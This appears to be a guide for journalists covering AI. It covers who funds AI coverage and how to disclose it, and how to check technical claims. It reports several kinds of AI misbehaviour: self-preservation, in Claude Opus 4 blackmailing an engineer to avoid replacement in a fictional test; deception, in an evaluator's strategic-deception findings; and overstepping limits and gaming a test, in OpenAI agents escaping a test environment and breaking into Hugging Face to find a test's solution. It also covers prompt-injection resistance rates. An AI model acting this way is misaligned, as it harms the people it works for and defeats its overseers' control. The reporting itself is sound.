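Training for science and climate reporters is the natural place to look for stronger evidence. The closest comparison is the Oxford Climate Journalism Network, which the Reuters Institute set up to help journalists cover climate change. Even good results there would apply only partly to AI workshops. Climate trainers can teach findings on which scientists largely agree, and a reporter who learns them will make fewer mistakes. At an AI workshop, much of what reporters learn is who disagrees with whom and why, which is useful but harder to measure. A course that follows the same people for months also differs from a one-day workshop in a Washington hotel.

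Editors can judge whether a conference trip was worth the money without waiting for a study. They can ask the reporter to list the people they met, then see six months later which of them appeared in stories, whether someone from outside the conference checked what they said, and whether any of those stories were unwelcome to the source.

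## Who pays for AI coverage, and what to disclose

The Tarbell Center, which helped organise the Washington workshop for journalists, also pays reporters to cover AI in other organisations' newsrooms. Most of its money comes from people who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. AI companies spend money on journalism too. Some publishers sell articles to those companies, and others are suing them. Readers can't learn about these ties from an article unless its writer or editor discloses them.

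### The Tarbell Center and its donors

Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022 after taking part in Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme for people starting nonprofits. Open Philanthropy made an early grant of $575,000 to Training for Good, an organisation Crosson had co-founded, to support the Tarbell fellowship. The funder listed the grant under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction".

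On a 2025 fundraising page, the Tarbell Center said advanced AI could arrive in 5 to 20 years and might bring AI-enabled bioterrorism, loss of control or mass unemployment. It wanted reporting on AI to have "at least the urgency of other societal-scale challenges such as climate change". It said good journalism would hold companies to their voluntary safety promises, expose lobbying and catch early warnings of serious danger. Tarbell listed several reasons newsrooms might fail at this, including a lack of money and journalists' scepticism that such powerful AI could arrive within 20 years. It is therefore fairly open about wanting both to pay for more journalists and to change what journalists consider plausible.

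The fellowship is the largest of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's older programmes. According to the center's *Fellowship* page, fellows spend three months on a full-time, mostly remote training course, then nine months as reporters in a newsroom. Salaries run from $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows with at least seven years' experience. In 2025 the maximum stipend was $70,000. Hosts have included TIME, Bloomberg, *The Guardian*, *MIT Technology Review*, CBS News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

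Tarbell also gives reporting grants of $1,000 to $20,000 to freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). The money can pay for the journalist's time. Earlier grants supported a *Le Monde* article on testing the safety of AI models and an *MIT Technology Review* project on AI's energy use. Senior writers can apply for residencies, and Hashim's residency in 2024 grew into Transformer.

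In October 2026 Tarbell moved from supporting individual journalists to supporting whole newsrooms. It pledged at least $10 million by the end of 2027; a year earlier, it had planned only a $500,000 pilot. The first grants are $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence team and $480,000 for Roose and Newton's NPR show, "Machine Gods". *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the subjects Tarbell wants to fund, including frontier companies, lobbying, AI in China and effects on jobs. Most grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, though some could run to millions, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

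NPR had good reasons to accept. Congress had cut off all federal funding for public media the previous summer, and New England Public Media's *NPR receives $113 million in charitable gifts* (2026) describes NPR turning to philanthropists for money to replace its technology. One of them, Connie Ballmer, gave $80 million, 320 times Tarbell's grant to the Power and Influence team. Her husband used to run Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Tarbell's grant still deserves more attention from readers of AI news because, unlike Ballmer's gift, it pays for AI coverage.

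Tarbell's money comes overwhelmingly from one donor. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, has these totals for 2022 to 2026:

| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23.1 million | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2.1 million | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,000 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Seven smaller donors | $39,000 | 0.2% |

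Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away their fortune through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. So was Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. These investments give more reason to suspect Tarbell's donors of favouring Anthropic than of favouring AI companies in general.

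Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* names seven donors missing from the list, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, so Coefficient Giving's true share is probably a little lower. Manifund's total still includes $28,650 that Tarbell raised on Manifund's site and returned in September 2026. Tarbell objected to Manifund hiring Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

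### Company money, and publishers in court

OpenAI pays for journalism programmes. In September 2026 it added $10 million to fellowships at the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local news, doubling its total contribution. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that half of the new money is credits for OpenAI's products and that OpenAI is the only funder of this round. OpenAI has also supported the American Journalism Project.

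The new Lenfest money is as large as Tarbell's whole pledge to newsrooms, but it funds fellowships that help newsrooms use AI, whereas Tarbell pays people to report on it. A local paper that builds its tools on free credits could become reluctant to annoy the company that supplies them, though there is no public evidence that this has happened.

In April 2026 OpenAI went further and bought TBPN, a daily online talk show about technology and business. An owner has much more control than a donor, since it can replace the hosts. A reporter who quotes an interview from the show should disclose who owns it, especially when the guest works for OpenAI or a competitor.

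Publishers have financial dealings with AI companies besides donations. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay to license articles from News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, and Vox Media, whose titles then included The Verge. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in late 2023 for using its work without permission. By July 2026 it was one of 17 media organisations accusing OpenAI in a court filing of withholding evidence, as *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026) reported. The *Inquirer* published that story even though its owner, the Lenfest Institute, had received money from OpenAI.

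These arrangements give the publisher an interest even if its reporters have never taken outside money. A newspaper suing OpenAI would benefit if the public came to see the company as dishonest, while one that licenses its archive to OpenAI has a reason to want the company to stay in business.

Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, funds critical reporting on technology and also owns part of an AI company. Its support for reporting includes a fund that offers at least $5,000 per project (Omidyar Network, 2025). In 2024 it joined the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation in buying just under 50,000 Anthropic shares from the bankrupt FTX, and said the purchase reflected its support for safe and responsible AI.

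### The complaint to NBC

NBC News took on a Tarbell fellow in September 2025, a month before it announced major layoffs. In mid-October it published the fellow's story about OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits. The story didn't mention that one of those nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute, had given money to Tarbell, which was paying the reporter.

*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI privately complained to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, not the reporting itself. NBC then quietly added a disclosure. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani.

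Crosson told Tani that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles, and called it telling that OpenAI had tried to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Naina Bajekal, a spokesperson for Coefficient Giving, said the organization had no involvement in coverage decisions. Bajekal was previously executive editor of TIME, which has hosted four Tarbell fellows. An executive at another outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy when it should have been examining its own conduct.

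Tani, Semafor's media editor, took a position between the two. He credited the fellows with interesting work and real scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But he thought that, with trust in the media at a record low, editors might want to think twice before taking in journalists paid by an outside group with an ideological point of view. Semafor had taken on a Tarbell fellow earlier that year and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani disclosed this in a parenthesis but didn't say why the agreement ended. He also asked an expert on media ethics in nonprofits for an opinion, but the expert, who had ties to one of the organisations involved, declined to give one.

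OpenAI was right that readers should have known that one of the injured parties in the story was a donor to the reporter's employer. That is a very clear connection, but it is no reason to doubt the article, in which nobody seems to have found an error.

The disclosure may also have named the less important donor. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* says NBC told readers that the Future of Life Institute partly funds Tarbell. The institute's $150,000 is a tiny part of what Tarbell has received since 2022, though it was a larger part of the total in 2025. Tarbell's largest donor distributes the fortune of an early investor in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. Readers of a story that embarrasses OpenAI might want to know about that donor at least as much as about the institute.

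### Whether donors direct stories

Tarbell says it has one firewall between its donors and its own work and another between itself and the newsrooms it funds. People at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media confirmed to Tani that fellows work under their host newsrooms' editors. Roose told Semafor that Newton had worked with Tarbell before, through Platformer, and that Tarbell had not interfered. Nonprofit newsrooms commonly make similar promises. Proof News, whose donors include Omidyar Network, follows an Institute for Nonprofit News standard that separates coverage decisions from all sources of revenue.

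All these assurances come from people who give or receive the money. No case has come to light in which a donor ordered, changed or stopped a story, and that is better evidence because OpenAI, the *Examiner* and others had every reason to publicise one. Some funded journalists have also written things their funders are unlikely to have liked. Omidyar Network lists Garrison Lovely among its former Reporters in Residence, a paid programme. Lovely writes Obsolete, which reported that Anthropic was backing away from its safety commitments.

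A newsroom that wants its grant renewed might avoid stories its donor would dislike, even if the donor never gives orders. When an editor decides against an investigation for that reason, there is no evidence for outsiders to find. The lack of known cases is therefore reassuring about direct interference, but much less so about this kind of caution.

### Whether money decides who covers AI

Funding affects who covers AI, and Tarbell says it intends this effect. Applicants to its fellowship take a work test and an interview with Tarbell before any newsroom interviews them, so editors choose from people Tarbell has already approved. Tarbell says it judges applicants on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideology. But someone who thinks talk of advanced AI is mostly marketing may be less likely to apply, or to seem knowledgeable to an organisation that lists this kind of scepticism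 as a problem.

The fellowship grew from seven people in 2024 to 16 in 2025, the year Hashim estimated that there were about 20 other full-time AI reporters worldwide. Even if the real figure was several times that, one nonprofit was paying for a noticeable share of the beat. NBC, for example, was cutting staff while somebody else paid for a reporter on AI.

It is harder to say whether the fellows write differently from their colleagues. The *Examiner* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found safety and regulation among the most frequent subjects, but it didn't publish counts or compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets. Its examples included deepfakes, cheating, biased models, chatbots that encourage self-harm and the energy use of data centres. Any technology desk would have covered these in 2025, and several matter more to people who find effective altruists'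 fears far-fetched. The *Examiner* also noted positive stories, including one in the *South China Morning Post* about AI making a Chinese company's research more efficient.

The safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, whom several fellows had interviewed, wrote on Tarbell's fundraising page that they had usually read the paper and made fewer factual errors than the average journalist. He said that their questions were often critical, too. Hobbhahn was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time, which makes him a friendly witness and also shows how easily a source can become a donor. (The donation was among those that Tarbell returned.)

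A fair test would have people code the subjects, sources and errors in articles by the fellows and by staff reporters at the same outlets, with the names removed. It might show that fellows write more about catastrophic risk. Whether that is a distortion or a correction would depend on how much attention the subject deserves, which Tarbell and its critics already disagree about.

Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, differs in that it declares a point of view. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* says the editors believe there is a real chance that AI will soon reshape society and pose large risks, and that they cover AI through that lens. It also names Coefficient Giving as the main funder. Readers who find this page know what to expect from Transformer, but readers of NBC or TIME have no reason to look for a statement about who pays one reporter's salary.

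### Whether readers find out

Disclosure is the easiest part to check, and the record is patchy. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Omidyar Network (2025) says it encourages journalists and outlets to disclose its funding. Neither funder controls what newsrooms publish, nor should it, so disclosure depends on an editor knowing about the money and thinking it matters.

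News outlets sometimes disclose a funder's stake in an AI company late. *The Guardian* launched a series with Omidyar Network's support without mentioning that the network owned Anthropic shares. It later added a note about the purchase and the firewall between its own revenue and journalism. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, objected that the note didn't give the size of the investment.

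In November 2026 a similar dispute reached *The New York Times*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 described it in *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), which summarizes a report by ZeroHedge, a combative American financial site. On November 17 the *Times* announced that it had hired Jasmine Sun as an opinion writer on AI. The next day, as Anthropic set the price for its stock market listing, the *Times* published Sun's article on what the company's employees believe about safety. Sun had held a $50,000 Omidyar residency in the first half of the year, and Omidyar Network's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $55 million when the shares began trading. Sun's article didn't mention the connection.

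ZeroHedge also pointed out that Tarbell had supported Sun. Crosson replied that Tarbell had paid for a different article, an August piece about data centres that disclosed the grant. There is no direct evidence that any investor influenced what Sun wrote for the *Times*. ZeroHedge's report contained no response from the paper. Still, a one-sentence disclosure in the original article would have left ZeroHedge with very little to report.

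Some newsrooms have simple rules for funding and disclosure. Mother Jones' *Editorial Standards and Practices* allows donations for coverage of broad topics but requires the story to disclose any conflict that a reader could reasonably perceive. The Examination, a nonprofit newsroom, discloses its partners and any money behind a collaboration in a prominent place, such as the top of the story.

Transformer promises to disclose the relationship when it reports on its funders or interviews people who work for them. Read literally, this promise doesn't cover a story about a company in which a funder's founder has invested, or about that company's competitors. On November 9, 2026, Transformer's editor called for Jensen Huang to resign as head of Nvidia. The ethics page showed who funds Transformer, but few people who read an opinion piece go on to open an ethics page.

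### A disclosure for one article

Suppose a Tarbell fellow at a regional newspaper writes about a state bill that would require outside audits of frontier AI models. The Future of Life Institute is campaigning for the bill, Anthropic supports it and OpenAI opposes it. The newspaper's owner licenses its archive to OpenAI.

The usual note, "The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supported this work," would be true but nearly useless, because most readers have never heard of Tarbell and "supported" could mean a travel grant or a year's salary.

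To write a better one, the editor can list everyone who pays the reporter or the newspaper, including the donors behind an intermediary such as Tarbell, and ask what each of them stands to gain or lose from the bill. The EA Infrastructure Fund has taken no position on it, so it can stay out. The Future of Life Institute wants the bill to pass. Coefficient Giving belongs in the note because of Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic. The licensing deal belongs there too, even though it might pull the newspaper in the opposite direction, because a newspaper that discloses only the reporter's funding gives a lopsided account of its own interests. The result might read:

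> The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, pays this reporter's salary. Its donors include the Future of Life Institute, which is campaigning for the bill. Tarbell's largest donor, Coefficient Giving, distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. This newspaper's owner licenses articles to OpenAI. None of these organisations saw the story before publication.

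The editor has to check the last sentence like any other factual claim and cut it if it isn't true. If the story quotes an evaluator or campaigner who gets money from one of the same donors, the disclosure belongs beside the quote.

A five-sentence disclosure is long for a short news story, and readers stop noticing disclosures that appear under every article. For an article about AI tutors in local schools that mentions none of these organisations, the first sentence is enough. On the radio, the presenter could say that a group funded partly by supporters of the bill pays the reporter's salary.

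Disclosing the amount of funding is useful when it would change a reader's mind. Omidyar Network's $55 million stake is worth stating, as is the small size of the Future of Life Institute's gift if somebody claims it bought the story. Totals go out of date quickly, so a newspaper that prints one should say when it was counted. Fox News put Coefficient Giving's support for Tarbell at more than $4.7 million, about a fifth of Manifund's figure.

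Newsrooms have no settled rule on how long a past grant matters. Sun held the residency in the first half of 2026 and the article on Anthropic came out that November, so a rule that covered only current funding would have missed the residency. A newsroom could ask freelancers and new staff to list their outside funding from the previous two years and let an editor decide what is relevant to each story. A disclosure added after publication should include the date and the reason, because readers who discover an unannounced change will wonder what else the newsroom altered.

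## Checking a technical claim before publication

Technical claims in AI stories often come from a research paper, an incident report, a post on X or a system card, which is the document a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests and known risks. Reporters usually have a few hours and can't repeat the test, but that is enough time to find out what a result means. A question that takes ten minutes to answer would have prevented some of the best-known errors in AI coverage.

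### Questions to ask of a long document

The system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, was 120 pages long. Willison (2025), in *System Card*, noted that this was nearly three times the length of the card for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A reporter on deadline can read the summary of findings, search the rest for the behaviour the story is about, and then read the whole page around every number they plan to print. Six questions are worth answering before writing:

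1. What exactly did the company test? It may have been the released model, an earlier version, or a model with its safeguards switched off.
2. What was the setting? An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and testers often build an artificial situation for it. Searching for "fictional", "simulated" and "designed to" usually finds the description.
3. How often did the behaviour occur, and out of how many attempts? A percentage may apply to only one version of one test.
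4. What is the comparison? Without one, nobody can tell whether a number is high or whether things are getting worse.
5. Who checked the result, and what did they get to see?
6. What do the authors say the result doesn't show? This is often in the last paragraph of a section, after a "however".

Asking the fourth question can lead to a story by itself. Willison noticed a table on prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden text on a web page or a pop-up to try to hijack the model. With safeguards on, Opus 4 stopped 89% of the attacks and the older Sonnet 3.7 stopped 88%. With safeguards off, the older model did slightly better, at 74% against 71%. A reporter who wrote that the new model resists hijacking better would be right only about the results with safeguards on.

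If the document doesn't answer one of the six questions, the reporter can ask the company. A refusal to answer may belong in the story.

### The blackmail test

The most widely reported result in that system card came from a test in which Claude worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The testers gave it emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic reported that Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing Claude's values. The rate was higher when the replacement seemed to have different values.

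In the same document, Anthropic describes such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit". This is consistent with the 84% figure, which is the rate within a scenario that Anthropic had deliberately narrowed until the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. Given more options, Claude strongly preferred actions such as emailing a plea to the people in charge. "Rare" refers to how hard it was to produce such behaviour at all. Neither the 84% nor "rare" is an estimate of how likely a customer's copy of Claude is to blackmail someone, though Anthropic said it had seen no sign of such a tendency in ordinary use.

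Here are three of the headlines:

- BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*
- Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025)
- Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators*

The BBC's headline presents one scenario as a general rule, which is false because Claude usually tried something else when it could. Ynetnews replaced an invented engineer with the real people who built the model. The Axios headline is the most accurate, because a test can show an ability, but readers wouldn't guess from it that there had been a test.

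The articles were much better than the headlines, which left out the test setting. The BBC explained further down that the company was fictional and the choices limited, and Fortune (2025) called the test "highly contrived", so the reporters had evidently understood the system card. Reporters often don't write their own headlines, but they can put the setting in the first sentence and suggest a headline that fits the space, such as "In safety test, AI chose blackmail over being replaced", which is shorter than the BBC's.

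The result also deserves attention even though the setting was artificial, because testers build extreme situations to find out what a system might do before a customer does. Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often than earlier Claude models, and Aengus Lynch, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that blackmail appeared in every company's frontier models. A fair sentence for the story would be: "In a test at a fictional company, Anthropic's new model threatened to expose an engineer's affair in 84% of runs, when its only alternative was to be replaced."

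According to the system card, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of the model, found more strategic deception than in any frontier model it had studied before, and advised against deploying it. Anthropic attributed the results largely, though not entirely, to that version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which it said it had mostly fixed before release. Writing "Experts told Anthropic not to release its new AI" would leave readers thinking that the company had ignored them. But Apollo's test of the early version couldn't show whether the fix worked, so a reporter could have asked Anthropic whether anyone outside the company had repeated the tests on the final model.

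### The simulated drone

At a conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation in which the Air Force was training a drone to destroy missile sites. The drone earned points for each site, but a human operator sometimes refused permission to fire. "It killed the operator," Hamilton said. After the trainers taught the drone not to do that, he said, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

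Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI* traced how the story spread. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which organised the conference, published a long summary on May 26 with three paragraphs on Hamilton's talk. Few people noticed until May 31, when screenshots began circulating on social media, often without mentioning that the deaths were simulated. On June 1 Vice ran the headline "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, 'Kills' Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test", which drew tens of thousands of interactions within hours, according to Channel 4. Insider and Fox News ran similar stories.

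Insider also asked the Air Force, which replied that it had not run any such simulation. On June 2 the society added a note to its summary. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) quotes the note, in which Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military.

The early stories quoted Hamilton accurately, and attributing the story to him must have felt safe because he was a senior officer speaking about his own field to a respectable audience. But the reporters had no source for the event itself. Nobody had a date, a place, the name of the drone or a written report. The War Zone, a specialist outlet, noticed much of this in *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*. It listed unanswered questions about the test, including when it took place and what safeguards it had,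 and published the article before the Air Force had replied.

A call to Hamilton to ask when he ran the test and who could show the results would have settled whether it took place. The Air Force's press office was a weaker source because, as The War Zone pointed out, headquarters might not know about a small experiment at one base, and because any military would want to deny such a test. Reporters who saw the summary when it came out had six days to reach him before the headlines appeared.

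A call to an outside expert would at least have raised doubts. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop (*What the Pentagon can learn*, 2023) that his first thought was to ask what had happened. Systems that learn by collecting points do surprising things, he said, but usually because they take instructions literally or find a loophole. One that learned to play Tetris paused the game just before losing so that it never lost. The drone story fit this pattern, which is probably why so many people believed it. Hamilton still called it a plausible outcome. "Air Force officer describes how an AI drone might turn on its operator" would have been an accurate headline and a reasonable story.

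### OpenAI and the Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left thousands of problems scattered across papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He also claimed partial results on 11 more.

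Bloom objected at once. The Decoder explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post. The Decoder also pointed out that finding forgotten papers that use unfamiliar terminology saves mathematicians a lot of time, and that this useful part of the story was getting lost. "Found solutions" can mean discovering a proof or finding one already published, and a reporter could have learned which it was just by asking Bloom.

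Other people made the same mistake afterwards. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, announced on Christmas morning that an AI model had solved Problem 333. Within hours another user found that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that, of 700 problems marked "open" on Bloom's site, it had solved four and found old solutions to nine others. At that time, a "newly solved" Erdős problem had more likely than not been solved before.

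Some commentators drew a bigger conclusion from Weil's post. In a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) took it as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". The post was evidence that OpenAI staff had been careless about a claim, but rather weak evidence about what the next models would do.

Seven months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The problem is to find the most pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart when you place a given number of points on a flat surface. With nine points, a straight line gives eight such pairs and a three-by-three grid gives 12. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that, for large numbers of points, no arrangement does much better than a carefully spaced grid, where the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than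 the number of points. The model found arrangements that do better. For infinitely many values of *n*, they place *n* points so that at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs are one unit apart, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Erdős's conjecture implied that no such δ existed. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014.

This time the checks supported the claim. The problem was famous, and Noga Alon of Princeton said that every mathematician in the field had thought about it, so a forgotten solution was very unlikely. OpenAI published the proof, and nine mathematicians from outside the company worked through it and wrote a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Tim Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, wrote that he would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation. Bloom, who had rebutted the October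 claim, was one of the nine, so a reporter could have checked either story by emailing him.

A reporter who had decided in October never to believe OpenAI about mathematics would have got the bigger story wrong. Disbelief can feel rigorous, but somebody still has to read the proof, whether or not the reporter believes the claim.

According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the experts saw the proof and an edited version of the model's reasoning, but not its original output. The proof is correct regardless of what produced it, but OpenAI is the source for how the model found it, including the statement that the company hadn't built the model for this problem. A story can therefore say as fact that an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and attribute the description of how it worked to the company. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, another of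 the nine, also criticized the model for using ideas very similar to ones in the existing literature without crediting them, a point most short stories would have had no room for.

A single success also doesn't show how often a system succeeds. OpenAI said it had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but its announcement was about one of them. A second DeepMind team reported in the same month that its agent had solved nine of 353 open problems, or about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. Readers need to know about both individual successes and success rates to understand what these systems could do in May 2026.

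### GPT-6.2 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

A benchmark score makes little sense unless the reader knows about the software that produced it, whereas mathematicians can check a proof without knowing anything about the software that wrote it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. The nonprofit ARC Prize tested the games on ordinary members of the public, who could solve them all. When it launched the test in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%.

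In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it remembers between moves and which tools it can use.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two harnesses in its analysis of an earlier version of the model. The standard harness is the same for every company, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted one uses features its maker designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that it can build on earlier work. ARC Prize reports both results because the standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the adapted one shows how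 well a model does with the tools its maker intended. The earlier version scored from 17.5% to 99.9%, depending on the harness and how much reasoning the testers allowed.

OpenAI used the higher figure in its September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and didn't name the setup there. The same day, a trade publication reported both results in a 12-word headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained the difference clearly, but its headline gives the model too little credit. The harness didn't play the games, and 62.7% on the standard setup was itself a record.

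The test setup can also change which model scores higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, without naming a harness for either. On the standard harness, Fable led 79% to 70.3%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A journalist that week could have cited scores to support either "OpenAI beats Anthropic on reasoning test" or the reverse.

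An accurate version would be:

> OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games, and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. In March, leading models scored under 1%.

The standard score comes first because it is the fairer comparison with the March figure. "From under 1% to 100% in eight months" combines an improvement in the models with a change in the setup, and "from under 1% to 70%" is astonishing enough. A reporter with room for another sentence should add that a perfect score isn't AGI. ARC Prize said the same about the 99.9% result in September, since the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and clear endings.

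### Reporting an incident while the facts change

A system card is more or less finished when it comes out, but the first public account of an incident may come from a victim who doesn't yet know what happened. That was the case in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The companies disclosed the incident over six weeks, according to three accounts taken together: The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

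| Date in 2026 | Who | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had broken in; nobody yet knew whose |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible |
| July 27 | Hugging Face | A detailed timeline and what the agents had reached |
| July 30 | Hugging Face | A correction clearing outsiders whom it had linked to the incident |
| August 26 | OpenAI and two research firms | Technical reports |

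A reporter writing on July 17 could not have named OpenAI, and the responsible thing was to say that the attacker was unknown. The date of the attack also took time to establish. On July 24 Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* dated the agents' escape from OpenAI's test environment to some time between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face's later analysis put the hacking between July 9 and 13, and Hugging Face then revised the duration again. A report that dated the attack to "earlier in July" would have remained accurate throughout.

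Hugging Face's first detailed account gave much more information than OpenAI's. Forlini (2026) put that difference in the headline, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. This was a good decision, because readers should know when one side gives much less information than the other. The August reports filled many of the gaps, but not all.

Who noticed first also matters. According to the summary in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI's July post said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the unusual activity, that Hugging Face had detected and stopped it on its own systems, and that the two teams had then got in touch. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI didn't know about the activity until Hugging Face went public. A quick reader of the post would assume that OpenAI caught its own models while the breach was happening,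 but the summary gives no times. Both accounts may be true if OpenAI's team went looking after July 16. Reporters should ask when OpenAI's team first saw the activity, and until somebody answers, a story should give both versions and say where each comes from.

Outlets differed most over what the agents were trying to do. Fortune called it a "rogue AI attack". The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* said two agents had "orchestrated" the hacking after "roaming the internet". The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures, lists a headline about models "breaking out of their cages". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is much drier, saying the models took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

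"Rogue" is fair if it means that the models did things nobody had authorised. Many readers will take it to mean that the models had plans of their own, but OpenAI's July account described something closer to cheating on a test, in which the models looked for the solution where they weren't allowed to. OpenAI's phrase understates what happened, which was a break-in at another company. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said there was "no malicious intent", but he was talking about OpenAI, so a reporter who applied the quote to the agents would misrepresent him.

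The safest approach is to describe the actions first, then attribute any explanation: "AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says the models were looking for a solution to the test." Readers may still find this alarming, with good reason.

### Corrections

On the day the Royal Aeronautical Society posted Hamilton's correction, Serbia's public broadcaster published a headline saying an American drone had killed its operator during a simulation, according to SeeCheck's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?*. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that retractions had come quickly but the damage was done. People who already distrusted the military decided it could have happened.

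How an outlet corrects a story can affect whether readers are still misled. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* has a new headline and an update above the old text, so the correction is hard to miss when opening the page. The War Zone also changed its headline and added updates, but left the original article underneath, which still refers to "the extremely worrying test" that Hamilton described. A reader who arrives halfway down, or a chatbot summarising the page, could easily treat the test as real. Both pages keep the false claim in their web addresses, which people see when somebody pastes a link. It's better to rewrite the affected passages and explain at the top what changed and when.

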